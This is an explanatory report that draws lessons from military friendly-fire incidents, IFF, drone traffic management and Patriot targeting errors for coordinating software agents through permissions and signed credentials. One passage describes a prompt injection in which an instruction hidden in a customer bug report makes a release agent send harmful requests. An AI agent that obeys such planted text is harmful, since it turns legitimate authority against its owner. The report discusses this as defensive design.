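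The current system accepts flights first come, first served, so B has to change its plan. According to *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025), this favours operators who can send their plans to the index fastest, and poor network conditions can put an operator at a disadvantage. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) adds that the rule can be unfair to operators who cannot plan far ahead. An auction would avoid that problem but would favour operators with more money. These arguments matter less when all the drones have the same owner, who can rank the flights by importance and move the less important one.

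Large reservations waste a lot of airspace. *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes* (2026) cites earlier results in which finer reservations nearly doubled the share of missions accepted. The paper proposes shrinking reservations further by predicting where each drone will fly. Smaller reservations leave less room for prediction errors, for example when the wind picks up.

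### US rules and the dispute over planning ahead

American operators must keep their drones in sight unless they have a waiver or exemption. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, according to GAO. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains that a service supplier needs a letter of acceptance tied to specific waivers because no certification process exists yet.

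In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight and certify the suppliers that would check flight plans for conflicts and monitor whether drones keep to them. Operators could act as their own suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. An owner with a large fleet could then run the whole system itself.

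The legal deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under review. Right of way is one contentious part. Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft, but the proposal would sometimes require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January.

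The industry also disagrees about how far advance planning can go. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter differ over whether to resolve conflicts before take-off or during flight. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Wing's Reinaldo Negron defends planning ahead, citing research and operational data from the American system. The delivery company Flytrex says nearly 10,000 of its flights a month overlap with other operators' flights, which is another sign that planning ahead works at a useful scale. That figure comes from a press release carried by sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), and it measures traffic, so it is weak evidence of safety.

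Critics reply that today's traffic is light, though both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. *Next-Generation Traffic Control in the National Airspace System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that experts are calling for a separate digital control system to resolve drone conflicts in real time, because first come, first served uses airspace inefficiently. According to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*, the start-up Skypuzzler is developing such a system and says it could provide the separation that heavier traffic needs.

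Advance planning has the advantage that a standard for it is already in use. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) points out that current designs for separating drones in flight don't define a radio channel, a message format or a limit on how old the data may be.

But plans also fail during flight. In the simulation in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, a drone that leaves its reserved block has 60 seconds to get a new plan before its operator must declare a contingency. In busy airspace, other operators keep filing plans, so the index could reject one attempt after another until the time runs out. An owner with many drones will therefore need both reservations to make conflicts rare and in-flight avoidance to handle those that remain.

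Reservations also can't protect an aircraft whose plan never reaches the others. The FAA's *UFT Final Report* describes a field test of the American system, which showed that the standard still needed work in several areas, including what to do when a supplier is unavailable. A more basic problem is a friendly operator who doesn't register at all.

### The laser shootdown of February 2026

On 25 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles from El Paso. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) reports that the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, so the military had shot down another US government agency's drone.

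In *Pentagon Laser Downs Customs Border Patrol Drone in Texas* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain, an unnamed official said the drone's operators had not told the laser unit about the launch. Two other unnamed officials said the military had not coordinated the use of the laser with the FAA beforehand and notified the agency only after the shootdown.

In a similar incident two weeks earlier, the border agency fired a military laser without coordinating with the FAA, which closed the airspace around El Paso for several hours. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that members of Congress saw that incident as another failure of coordination between agencies, but the transportation secretary said he did not think communication was the cause.

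A flight restriction already covered the area around Fort Hancock on 25 February. Restrictions keep most aircraft away, but they also make any aircraft inside the area look more suspicious. In a joint statement, the agencies called the border drone "seemingly threatening" and said it had been flying in military airspace. Flight restrictions had misled the F-15 pilots of 1994 in the same way.

The FAA responded by enlarging the restricted area until late June, and the agencies promised to cooperate more closely. On 10 April the FAA and the Pentagon announced that they had completed a safety assessment and put proper protocols in place. Bloomberg Law's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn't Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) reports their conclusion that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The safety of the border agency's drones still depends on whether their operators must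 now register each launch and whether the laser unit must check the register before firing.

### Separating software agents

Owners can separate software agents by the same methods. They have a big advantage over Colonel Starr because a computer can enforce a boundary even if the agent has no information about it. If an agent's account has no permission to change a folder, the agent can't change it by mistake.

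**Narrow permissions** are therefore a good place to start. In the company with five agents, the cost agent's account could allow it to delete only machines that are labelled as disposable and that the testing agent has not reserved. This restriction delays some useful work. If the cost agent finds an expensive runaway machine without a label, the machine keeps running until a person steps in.

Permissions also become outdated when someone gives an agent extra access for a single job and forgets to remove it, so it helps to put an expiry date on every exception. Unregistered users are harder to deal with. If the release agent starts a helper and shares its password with it, the computer can't tell the two apart. Each agent should have its own account, and an agent that starts another should have to register it.

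**Separate test databases** keep one agent's tests from disturbing another's. The company's database agent could then refresh its own data without spoiling a running test. But if a full copy takes 200 gigabytes, five agents need a terabyte, and most of that space will usually be idle. A small sample needs less storage but misses faults that appear only with large amounts of data. Copies also go out of date, so a program may pass its tests on last month's database and fail on the live one. Even with separate databases, two tests can interfere if they send messages to the same test email account.

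**Separate working copies** let coding agents edit the same file at once without overwriting each other. Git, the most widely used version-control program, can give each agent its own copy of a repository and its own branch, which is a separate line of changes. When someone combines the branches, Git flags any lines that both agents changed in different ways. Working copies take up little disk space, but some of the agents' work is wasted if their changes are incompatible. This becomes more likely the longer an agent works without updating its copy.

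**File ownership** is stricter. Each file belongs to one agent, and the others have to ask the owner to change it. This prevents competing edits, but it can leave agents with nothing to do. Suppose two agents each own half the files and have ten equally long tasks between them. If seven of the tasks concern the first agent's files, the work takes seven rounds instead of five, and the second agent is idle for four of them. Ownership also works badly for files that nearly every task changes, such as the list of outside libraries a program uses. It controls only what agents write, so an agent may still rely on a file that another agent is about to change.

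Agents' tasks can also overlap when the agents edit different files. Suppose one agent renames a function from "price" to "net_price" and updates every file that uses it. In another working copy, a second agent creates a page that calls the function by its old name. Git combines their work without a warning because they edited different files, and the new page crashes. Each agent's tests passed in its own copy, so only a test of the combined program would reveal the fault.

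## Making friendly systems recognisable to each other

Separation fails when someone strays across a boundary or launches a drone without registering it. A system then meets another unexpectedly and needs a way to recognise it as friendly. It can query the other system using identification friend or foe (IFF), or look it up on a shared map of reported positions. Armed forces call this position reporting blue force tracking, because their maps show friendly units in blue.

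### Asking a stranger for the code

On Western fighters, the IFF question goes out automatically when the radar detects a target, as The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains. In simplified form, the exchange has four steps:

1. A device called an interrogator sends the unknown aircraft a coded question by radio.
2. The other aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically, combines the question with a secret key and sends back the result.
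3. The interrogator does the same calculation with its own copy of the key. If the two results match, the pilot's display marks the aircraft as friendly.
4. At a set time, everyone on the same side changes to a new key.

If *q* is the question and *k* is the key, the answer is *r* = *f*(*k*, *q*), where *f* is easy to calculate with the key and practically impossible without it. The question is different each time, so an enemy can't record an old answer and replay it. Changing the key limits the damage if the enemy captures a transponder, but a friendly crew with yesterday's key will give the wrong answer.

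A correct answer is therefore strong evidence of a friend, but a missing answer doesn't show that the aircraft is an enemy. The transponder may be broken or have the wrong key, or the crew may have switched it off so that the enemy can't detect its replies. Airliners don't carry the military key. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that question-and-answer systems can only sort contacts into friends and unknowns, and that other methods have to find the enemies among the unknowns. One such method is to recognise the type of aircraft, but this works badly when both sides fly the same types.

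Suppose a battery's radar picks up 1,000 aircraft over a month, 980 friendly and 20 hostile. 95 percent of the friendly aircraft answer correctly, and no enemy has the key.

| Aircraft | Correct answer | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 931 | 49 |
| Hostile | 0 | 20 |

Every aircraft that answers correctly is a friend, but so are 49 of the 69 (71 percent) that don't. Silence raises the chance that an aircraft is hostile from 2 percent to 29 percent, but a battery that fired at every silent aircraft would still hit more friends than enemies. If better equipment allowed 99 percent of friends to answer, only about a third of the silent aircraft would be friendly.

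Aircraft had question-and-answer identification friend or foe (IFF) systems in the Second World War, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that developers were only starting to build them for land vehicles in 1993. Ground forces arguably needed them more. A Defense Department analysis of training and combat from 1990 to 1999, cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that ground forces were the victims in about 97 percent of friendly-fire incidents.

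Compatibility is another difficulty. Fighters and tanks can't shoot at each other, so they can use different identification systems. But a ground-attack aircraft can shoot at tanks and is a target for fighters, so it may need both systems.

### Looking for friends on a map

Blue force tracking lets a commander see where friendly units are before anyone aims at them. It also helps units find their way and work together, while an IFF device does little except prevent friendly fire. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore advised Congress to count only part of the cost of navigation and communication equipment when comparing that equipment with IFF.

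Tracking is imperfect because the map is always somewhat out of date. The most widely used American system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq exchanged positions between laptops by satellite. Troops found that their own position updated within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly units took several minutes. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in three minutes, so a gunner could see an empty patch on the map where a friendly vehicle had just arrived.

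Many units were missing from the map. The general who commanded the Army's V Corps said there had been too little time to produce more sets and too little satellite capacity to support them. The Marines had a separate network that relayed data between towers within sight of each other, and fast-moving troops often drove out of range. The American forces tried as many as nine tracking systems, which often couldn't share data. Pilots mostly learned the positions of friendly troops by radio, and some had to rely on what they could see from the cockpit.

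An empty area on the tracking map, like silence from an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, may mean that no friendly units are there or only that they have no working equipment. Tracking and IFF complement each other because a unit missing from the map can still reply to an IFF signal, but a single power failure can disable both.

### The frigate *Hessen*, February 2024

On 27 February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American MQ-9, a large military drone, over the Red Sea, but both missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that a US official confirmed the targeting and said the drone continued its mission undamaged.

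The explanation comes from the German news site Augengeradeaus, not from either government. It reported that the drone was flying with its transponder off and that the frigate fired only after asking nearby allies about it. If this is right, either the allies didn't know about the drone or the information didn't reach the ship in time.

The frigate had only just joined a European Union operation that protected shipping from Houthi attacks. Other allied warships in the area belonged to a separate American-led operation with the same purpose. Germany's defence minister confirmed that two hostile drones were downed on the day of the incident. A crew that expects attack drones has good reason to suspect a silent one, but the American drone would have looked just as suspicious on a day without attacks. The ship needed a list of friendly flights that covered both operations.

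### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Two years later, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters at about seven in the morning on 2 March, when it was still 1 March in Washington. All six crew members ejected safely.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave the official account the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and said the cause was under investigation. Jennings (2026) notes in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject* that neither government identified the Kuwaiti unit that fired.

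That is still the latest official finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cites CENTCOM's March statement and gives no additional cause. Toropin's Associated Press report of 6 December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), also attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

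According to The Aviationist, three anonymous sources familiar with initial reports told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, and an unnamed US official said its pilot fired three missiles. Another official said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM declined to comment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official account, because a country's air defences can include its fighters.

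In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that they had flown two F-5 fighters below 50 feet to bomb an American base in Kuwait, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti jet to shoot down the F-15s. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, notes that the F/A-18 account itself remained uncorroborated. The men hid their faces and had an interest in claiming success, so their story is weak evidence.

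If an F/A-18 did fire, it is unclear why its pilot didn't recognise the F-15Es, since both types carry IFF. The Aviationist suggests wrong codes or a malfunction, but adds that neither would be enough to justify firing. Standard Western procedure is for the pilot to identify an aircraft by sight when other methods fail. The official statements don't make clear whether anyone tried IFF or a visual check.

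### When one side has several commanders

Allies are separate principals who have agreed to act as one side, so the damage they do to each other is same-side harm in practice. It is harder to prevent than harm among one principal's own systems because no single principal can order all the allies to use the same keys, equipment or flight schedule. Each ally may also have secrets to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) technology too sensitive to share would be of limited use in a coalition, especially one formed in a hurry.

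Even when a single owner can impose one identification system on all its forces, they may still fail to recognise each other. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That assessment is preliminary, and a full investigation is under way (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. American Patriot batteries also misidentified an American aircraft in 2003.

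### Credentials for AI agents

Recognising an AI agent is harder in one respect, because it has no physical form to observe. Any program can identify itself as the release agent. An agent's behaviour is also weak evidence of who it belongs to, since two companies may build their agents on the same model, just as two air forces may fly the same fighter.

An agent needs a credential, a signed record that other programs can verify. The record should identify the agent, the person who authorised it and the task, and should have an expiry date. The owner also needs a way to revoke the credential early, for example if someone steals it.

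Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. This avoids a weakness of the simple IFF exchange, in which every aircraft on one side holds the same secret. If each agent has its own private key, someone who steals one can impersonate only that agent.

At the company with five agents described earlier, the product team wants to let customers choose a delivery date, so the release agent needs the database agent to add a column to the orders table. A product manager approves the job, and the company's identity service, the program that issues credentials, gives the release agent the following one.

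| Field | Entry | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Release agent, with its public key | Another program uses the agent's name. |
| Authorised by | Product manager | Nobody knows whom to ask about the change. |
| Task | Add delivery dates, release 412 | The agent uses an old approval for a new job. |
| Permitted action | Add one column to the orders table | The agent renames or deletes other columns. |
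| Recipient | Database agent | The agent uses the credential to give orders to the security agent. |
| Valid | Today, 14:00 to 16:00 | A forgotten credential works for months. |
| Serial number | 88142 | The owner can't revoke this credential without revoking others. |
| Signature | Identity service | The agent edits its own permissions. |

At 14:20 the release agent sends its request with the credential attached. The database agent then goes through these checks:

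1. It uses the identity service's public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record.
2. It sends the release agent a new random number to sign with its private key. A thief who has copied only the credential can't do this.
3. It checks the recipient and the time, and asks the identity service whether anyone has revoked number 88142.
4. It compares the request with the permitted action. Adding the column is allowed, but a request to delete the old one would fail here.
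5. If everything matches, it accepts the release agent's authority and logs the request with the serial number.

Ordinary software should do these checks, because a language model might let a persuasive request through. The second check is similar to an identification friend or foe (IFF) exchange, in which each challenge is new and only a system with the right key can answer it.

At 16:05 the same request would fail because the credential would have expired, even though the release agent would still be friendly. The database agent should refuse the request, since getting a new credential takes only a few minutes. Treating the release agent as an intruder and cutting it off from the network would be a mistake, because an expired credential, like a silent transponder, only leaves the sender unidentified.

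### Expiry, revocation and helpers

Short-lived credentials limit the harm from theft, but they can expire in the middle of a job. If adding the column takes three hours, a two-hour credential runs out before the work is done. The database agent then needs a rule for whether to finish, stop or undo the change. If stopping halfway would leave the table unusable, it's better for the agent to check before starting that the credential will last long enough.

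Revocation can also be slow to take effect. If the database agent saves time by downloading the list of revoked credentials only every five minutes, a revoked agent that makes two changes a second could make up to 600 more before the next download. Checking every request with the identity service removes this delay, but then no agent can prove its identity if the service fails. During such a failure, the company could let agents continue reading data but block deletions and payments.

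If the release agent starts a helper to test the new column, the helper's permissions should be no broader than the release agent's and should expire no later. The helper's credential should also record the chain of authority from the product manager to the release agent to the helper. Otherwise, revoking the release agent's access may leave the helper running.

### Agent identity standards in 2026

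Much of the technology already exists. OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another, supports credentials that expire and cover only certain actions. Getting different products to describe an agent's authority in the same way is harder.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for a project to demonstrate how companies could use existing identity standards for agents. The centre invited comments until 2 April on questions such as how an agent can prove its authority and how logs can link its actions to a person. The paper did not include a finished standard for companies to adopt.

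The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that develops login standards, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. It found that existing standards work reasonably well for agents within one organisation, but leave gaps when agents work across organisations or pass authority to other agents. It also recommended that an agent's credential show both the agent and the user it acts for. Many agents use the user's login, so a log doesn't show whether the agent or the user acted.

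Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for exchanging tasks between agents from different makers, addresses part of this problem. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. The publisher can sign the card so that others can check where it came from, but the protocol doesn't require a signature. Each operator also decides what a caller may do after logging in, so one product that supports Agent2Agent can give callers far more power than another.

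### Genuine friends can still do damage

On the fourth day of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American A-10 aircraft attacked a company of US Marines. Investigators found that a Marine air controller had called in the strike because he mistakenly believed his unit was the farthest north. The controller really was a Marine, so a better way to prove his identity would not have prevented the strike.

The release agent could make the same sort of mistake. Suppose it has a valid credential and asks for the new column at 14:20, unaware that the database agent is moving the orders table to another machine. The request passes every identity check, but carrying it out could leave the two copies of the table with different columns. The credential contains no information about the move, so the database agent also has to check its own current work before adding the column.

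An attacker can also hijack an agent without stealing its key. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone might hide an instruction in a customer's bug report, which the release agent then reads and follows. The release agent sends the harmful request itself and signs the random number correctly. The injection is a security problem, but the request looks to the database agent like an ordinary one from a fellow agent.

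Narrow permissions limit the damage in such cases. With the credential shown in the table, a hijacked release agent could add one unwanted column to the orders table, but couldn't delete the customers' orders. If its credential allowed any change to the database, the same checks would let the deletion through. Similarly, the database agent can stop an agent that drifts outside its task only if the credential describes the task precisely enough to show that the request falls outside it.

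Identity establishes who is acting, and a good credential also establishes what that agent may request. But whether the action is safe depends on the state of the database and on what the other agents are doing. The database agent should therefore check whether a backup or move is running before it changes a table, even when it trusts the agent making the request.

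## Deciding when a machine may act against something it cannot identify

When an identity check returns no answer, a system may have to act before anyone can find out more. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, a US Army air defence system that shot down two aircraft on its own side during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A third aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

### How Patriot chose its targets

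A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch the screens. A computer sorts the objects on the radar into classes, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

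According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), in semi-automatic mode the Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

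In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Hawley (2007) reviewed the system's history for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* and found that earlier tests had shown the computer sometimes misclassified objects. The crews' training did not include this information and taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

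### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq.

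The Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

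The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute could have spent some of it waiting. The British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

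US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

The day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot was warned that a radar was targeting him and assumed it was Iraqi, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He fired an anti-radiation missile. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the missile damaged the radar and that there were no American casualties.

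Pilots had become nervous about Patriot by then. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that Patriot radars had locked on to more than a few allied aircraft. The aircrews had to manoeuvre hard and call the radar planes to get the battery to break its lock. Each side's efforts to protect itself made it look more dangerous to the other.

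### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so a battery would fire as soon as someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it, and the matching reports made everyone more confident.

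An officer at the command centre then told the second battery to bring its launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. The battery fired and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the jets.

A soldier could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the missiles launched before anyone checked it. Riggs relies partly on unnamed sources, but he had spent weeks with the battalion as an embedded reporter. He writes that another crew, about 100 miles to the south, saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile. That crew had more time, so they examined the flight data despite an order to launch, and held their fire.

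There are two explanations of the original error. Central Command said the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says radar interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor's seeker found the jet while searching for the nonexistent missile. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

People also disagree about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, although an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thinks that was hindsight, since the crews had followed their training.

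### Why rare enemies make accurate classifiers dangerous

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate that Hawley puts at 18 percent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine enemy missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights and called the result a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio".

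The ratio depends on what one counts. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot crews chose not to engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1. Counting every observation of a friendly aircraft, rather than every flight, would raise it, because several batteries could see the same flight. The Board estimated that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

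There were two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or one in every 20,500. As with the Gulf War casualties, friendly fire made up a high percentage of losses largely because the enemy caused so few.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose a radar picks up 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. A classifier flags 95 percent of the hostile contacts and 1 percent of the friendly ones:

- **Hostile contacts flagged:** 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
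- **Friendly contacts flagged:** 990 × 0.01 = 9.9

When enemies are rare, about half of the contacts the classifier flags as enemies are friends, even though it classifies about 99 percent of all contacts correctly. That share is much lower when enemies are common.

| Hostile contacts in 1,000 | Hostile flagged | Friendly flagged | Friends among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
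| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |

The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, as in the top row. The invasion was closer to the bottom row. A test with equal numbers of friends and enemies would not have revealed the problem, so testers should use the mix they expect in the field.

Detecting more enemies hardly reduces the share of flagged contacts that are friends. Even if the classifier caught all 10 hostile contacts, that share would still be half. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce it to 9 percent.

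A second opinion can help even more if it is independent. If two classifiers of this quality make unrelated mistakes, they both flag about 9 of the 10 hostile contacts and only 0.1 of the 990 friendly ones, so 99 percent of the contacts that both flag are hostile. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 49 percent. The two batteries near Karbala had the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed to the people in the command centre.

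### A threshold for acting

Whether to fire depends on both the chance that the target is hostile and the loss each mistake would cause. Let *p* be the chance that the target is hostile, *F* the loss from hitting a friend and *H* the loss from sparing an enemy.

Firing is a mistake if the target is friendly, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire is a mistake if the target is hostile, so its expected loss is *pH*. Firing is better when

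(1 − *p*)*F* < *pH*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *H*), so the rule is to fire only if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If sparing an enemy would be as bad as hitting a friend, the threshold is 50 percent, and a flagged contact in the example falls just short at 49 percent. The threshold drops to 10 percent if sparing an enemy would be nine times as bad as hitting a friend, and rises to 80 percent if it would be only a quarter as bad.

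For the Tornado, *F* was two lives and an aircraft. *H* is harder to judge, because an anti-radiation missile might have killed the Patriot crew or only wrecked their radar, as the F-16's missile did the next day. Losing the radar would also have exposed the troops it protected. Even so, *H* was probably not many times larger than *F*, so the crew needed fairly strong evidence. They had only a broad computer category and an unanswered IFF query. The Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

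The F/A-18 case is different. Riggs was present when intelligence officers predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala. If a ballistic missile might kill hundreds of people, even a modest chance that the target is real justifies firing. The crew's best protection against a mistake was to check the target's speed, which would have changed the probability that it was real.

The rule can also account for the time that checking takes. Suppose a short wait would reveal what the target is, but would cause an extra loss *W* if it turned out to be hostile, perhaps because the interceptor would be less likely to hit. The expected loss from waiting is *pW*, so firing at once is better only if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*). If *W* is a tenth of *F*, this threshold is 91 percent. If waiting would make interception impossible, *W* equals *H* and the original threshold applies.

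Stricter firing rules can also weaken defence against real missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes Coyle, a former Pentagon weapons tester, who argued that crews needed much more restrictive rules if they could not tell a missile from an aircraft. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the area Patriot was defending.

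Making *H* smaller also raises the threshold. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who suggests letting an autonomous system accept more risk to itself. If only an unmanned radar or a cheap drone is in danger, its owner can let it wait or move closer. Applying a crewed vehicle's self-defence rules to an uncrewed one would lose this advantage.

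### The opposite error at Tower 22

Holding fire against an enemy can be just as deadly. On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 others.

The next day, two unnamed officials said the crew might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) described this account as preliminary. In February, an official told The Washington Post that the base may have missed the drone because it was flying low.

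The final investigation report, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained through a freedom of information request, gave a different explanation. At about 5.31 in the morning, an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south, while the watch team and their best camera were following the American drone as it landed. The explosion came four minutes later. Investigators blamed the team's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Some operators said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

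The friendly drone still contributed by drawing everyone's attention. The attackers may have timed the strike for its landing. The Army had also turned down the base's requests for a weapon that could shoot down drones and a radar better at detecting them. An enlisted soldier was in charge that night, and the crew did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions.

The crew could have ordered everyone to take cover, which requires much weaker evidence than firing a missile. A false alarm would have disturbed the sleep of about 350 people. If a commander would accept 1,000 such alarms to prevent one attack like this, *F* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, so the threshold is about 0.1 percent. An unknown object flying towards the base 90 minutes after a warning of a possible attack easily meets that threshold.

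That calculation treats each alarm separately, but false alarms do more harm as they accumulate. After several in a week, people might stop running to the bunkers, and the night crew was already exhausted. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of false alarms.

### Does a human in the loop solve the problem?

A common proposal is to require a person's approval before a machine does anything dangerous. The Defense Science Board recommended more human control over Patriot, and some evidence supports this. The crew south of Karbala saved the second F/A-18. According to Riggs, the day after White's death, the screen of the battery that had fired showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not believe the computer and held fire. In automatic mode with the launchers ready, Patriot could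 have fired at some of the 15.

However, people were also involved in both shootdowns. According to a Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings, the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that the order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch, but nobody checked the target first in either version.

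Experiments suggest this is normal behaviour. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight with gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it noticed 59 percent of the problems, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65 percent of the time.

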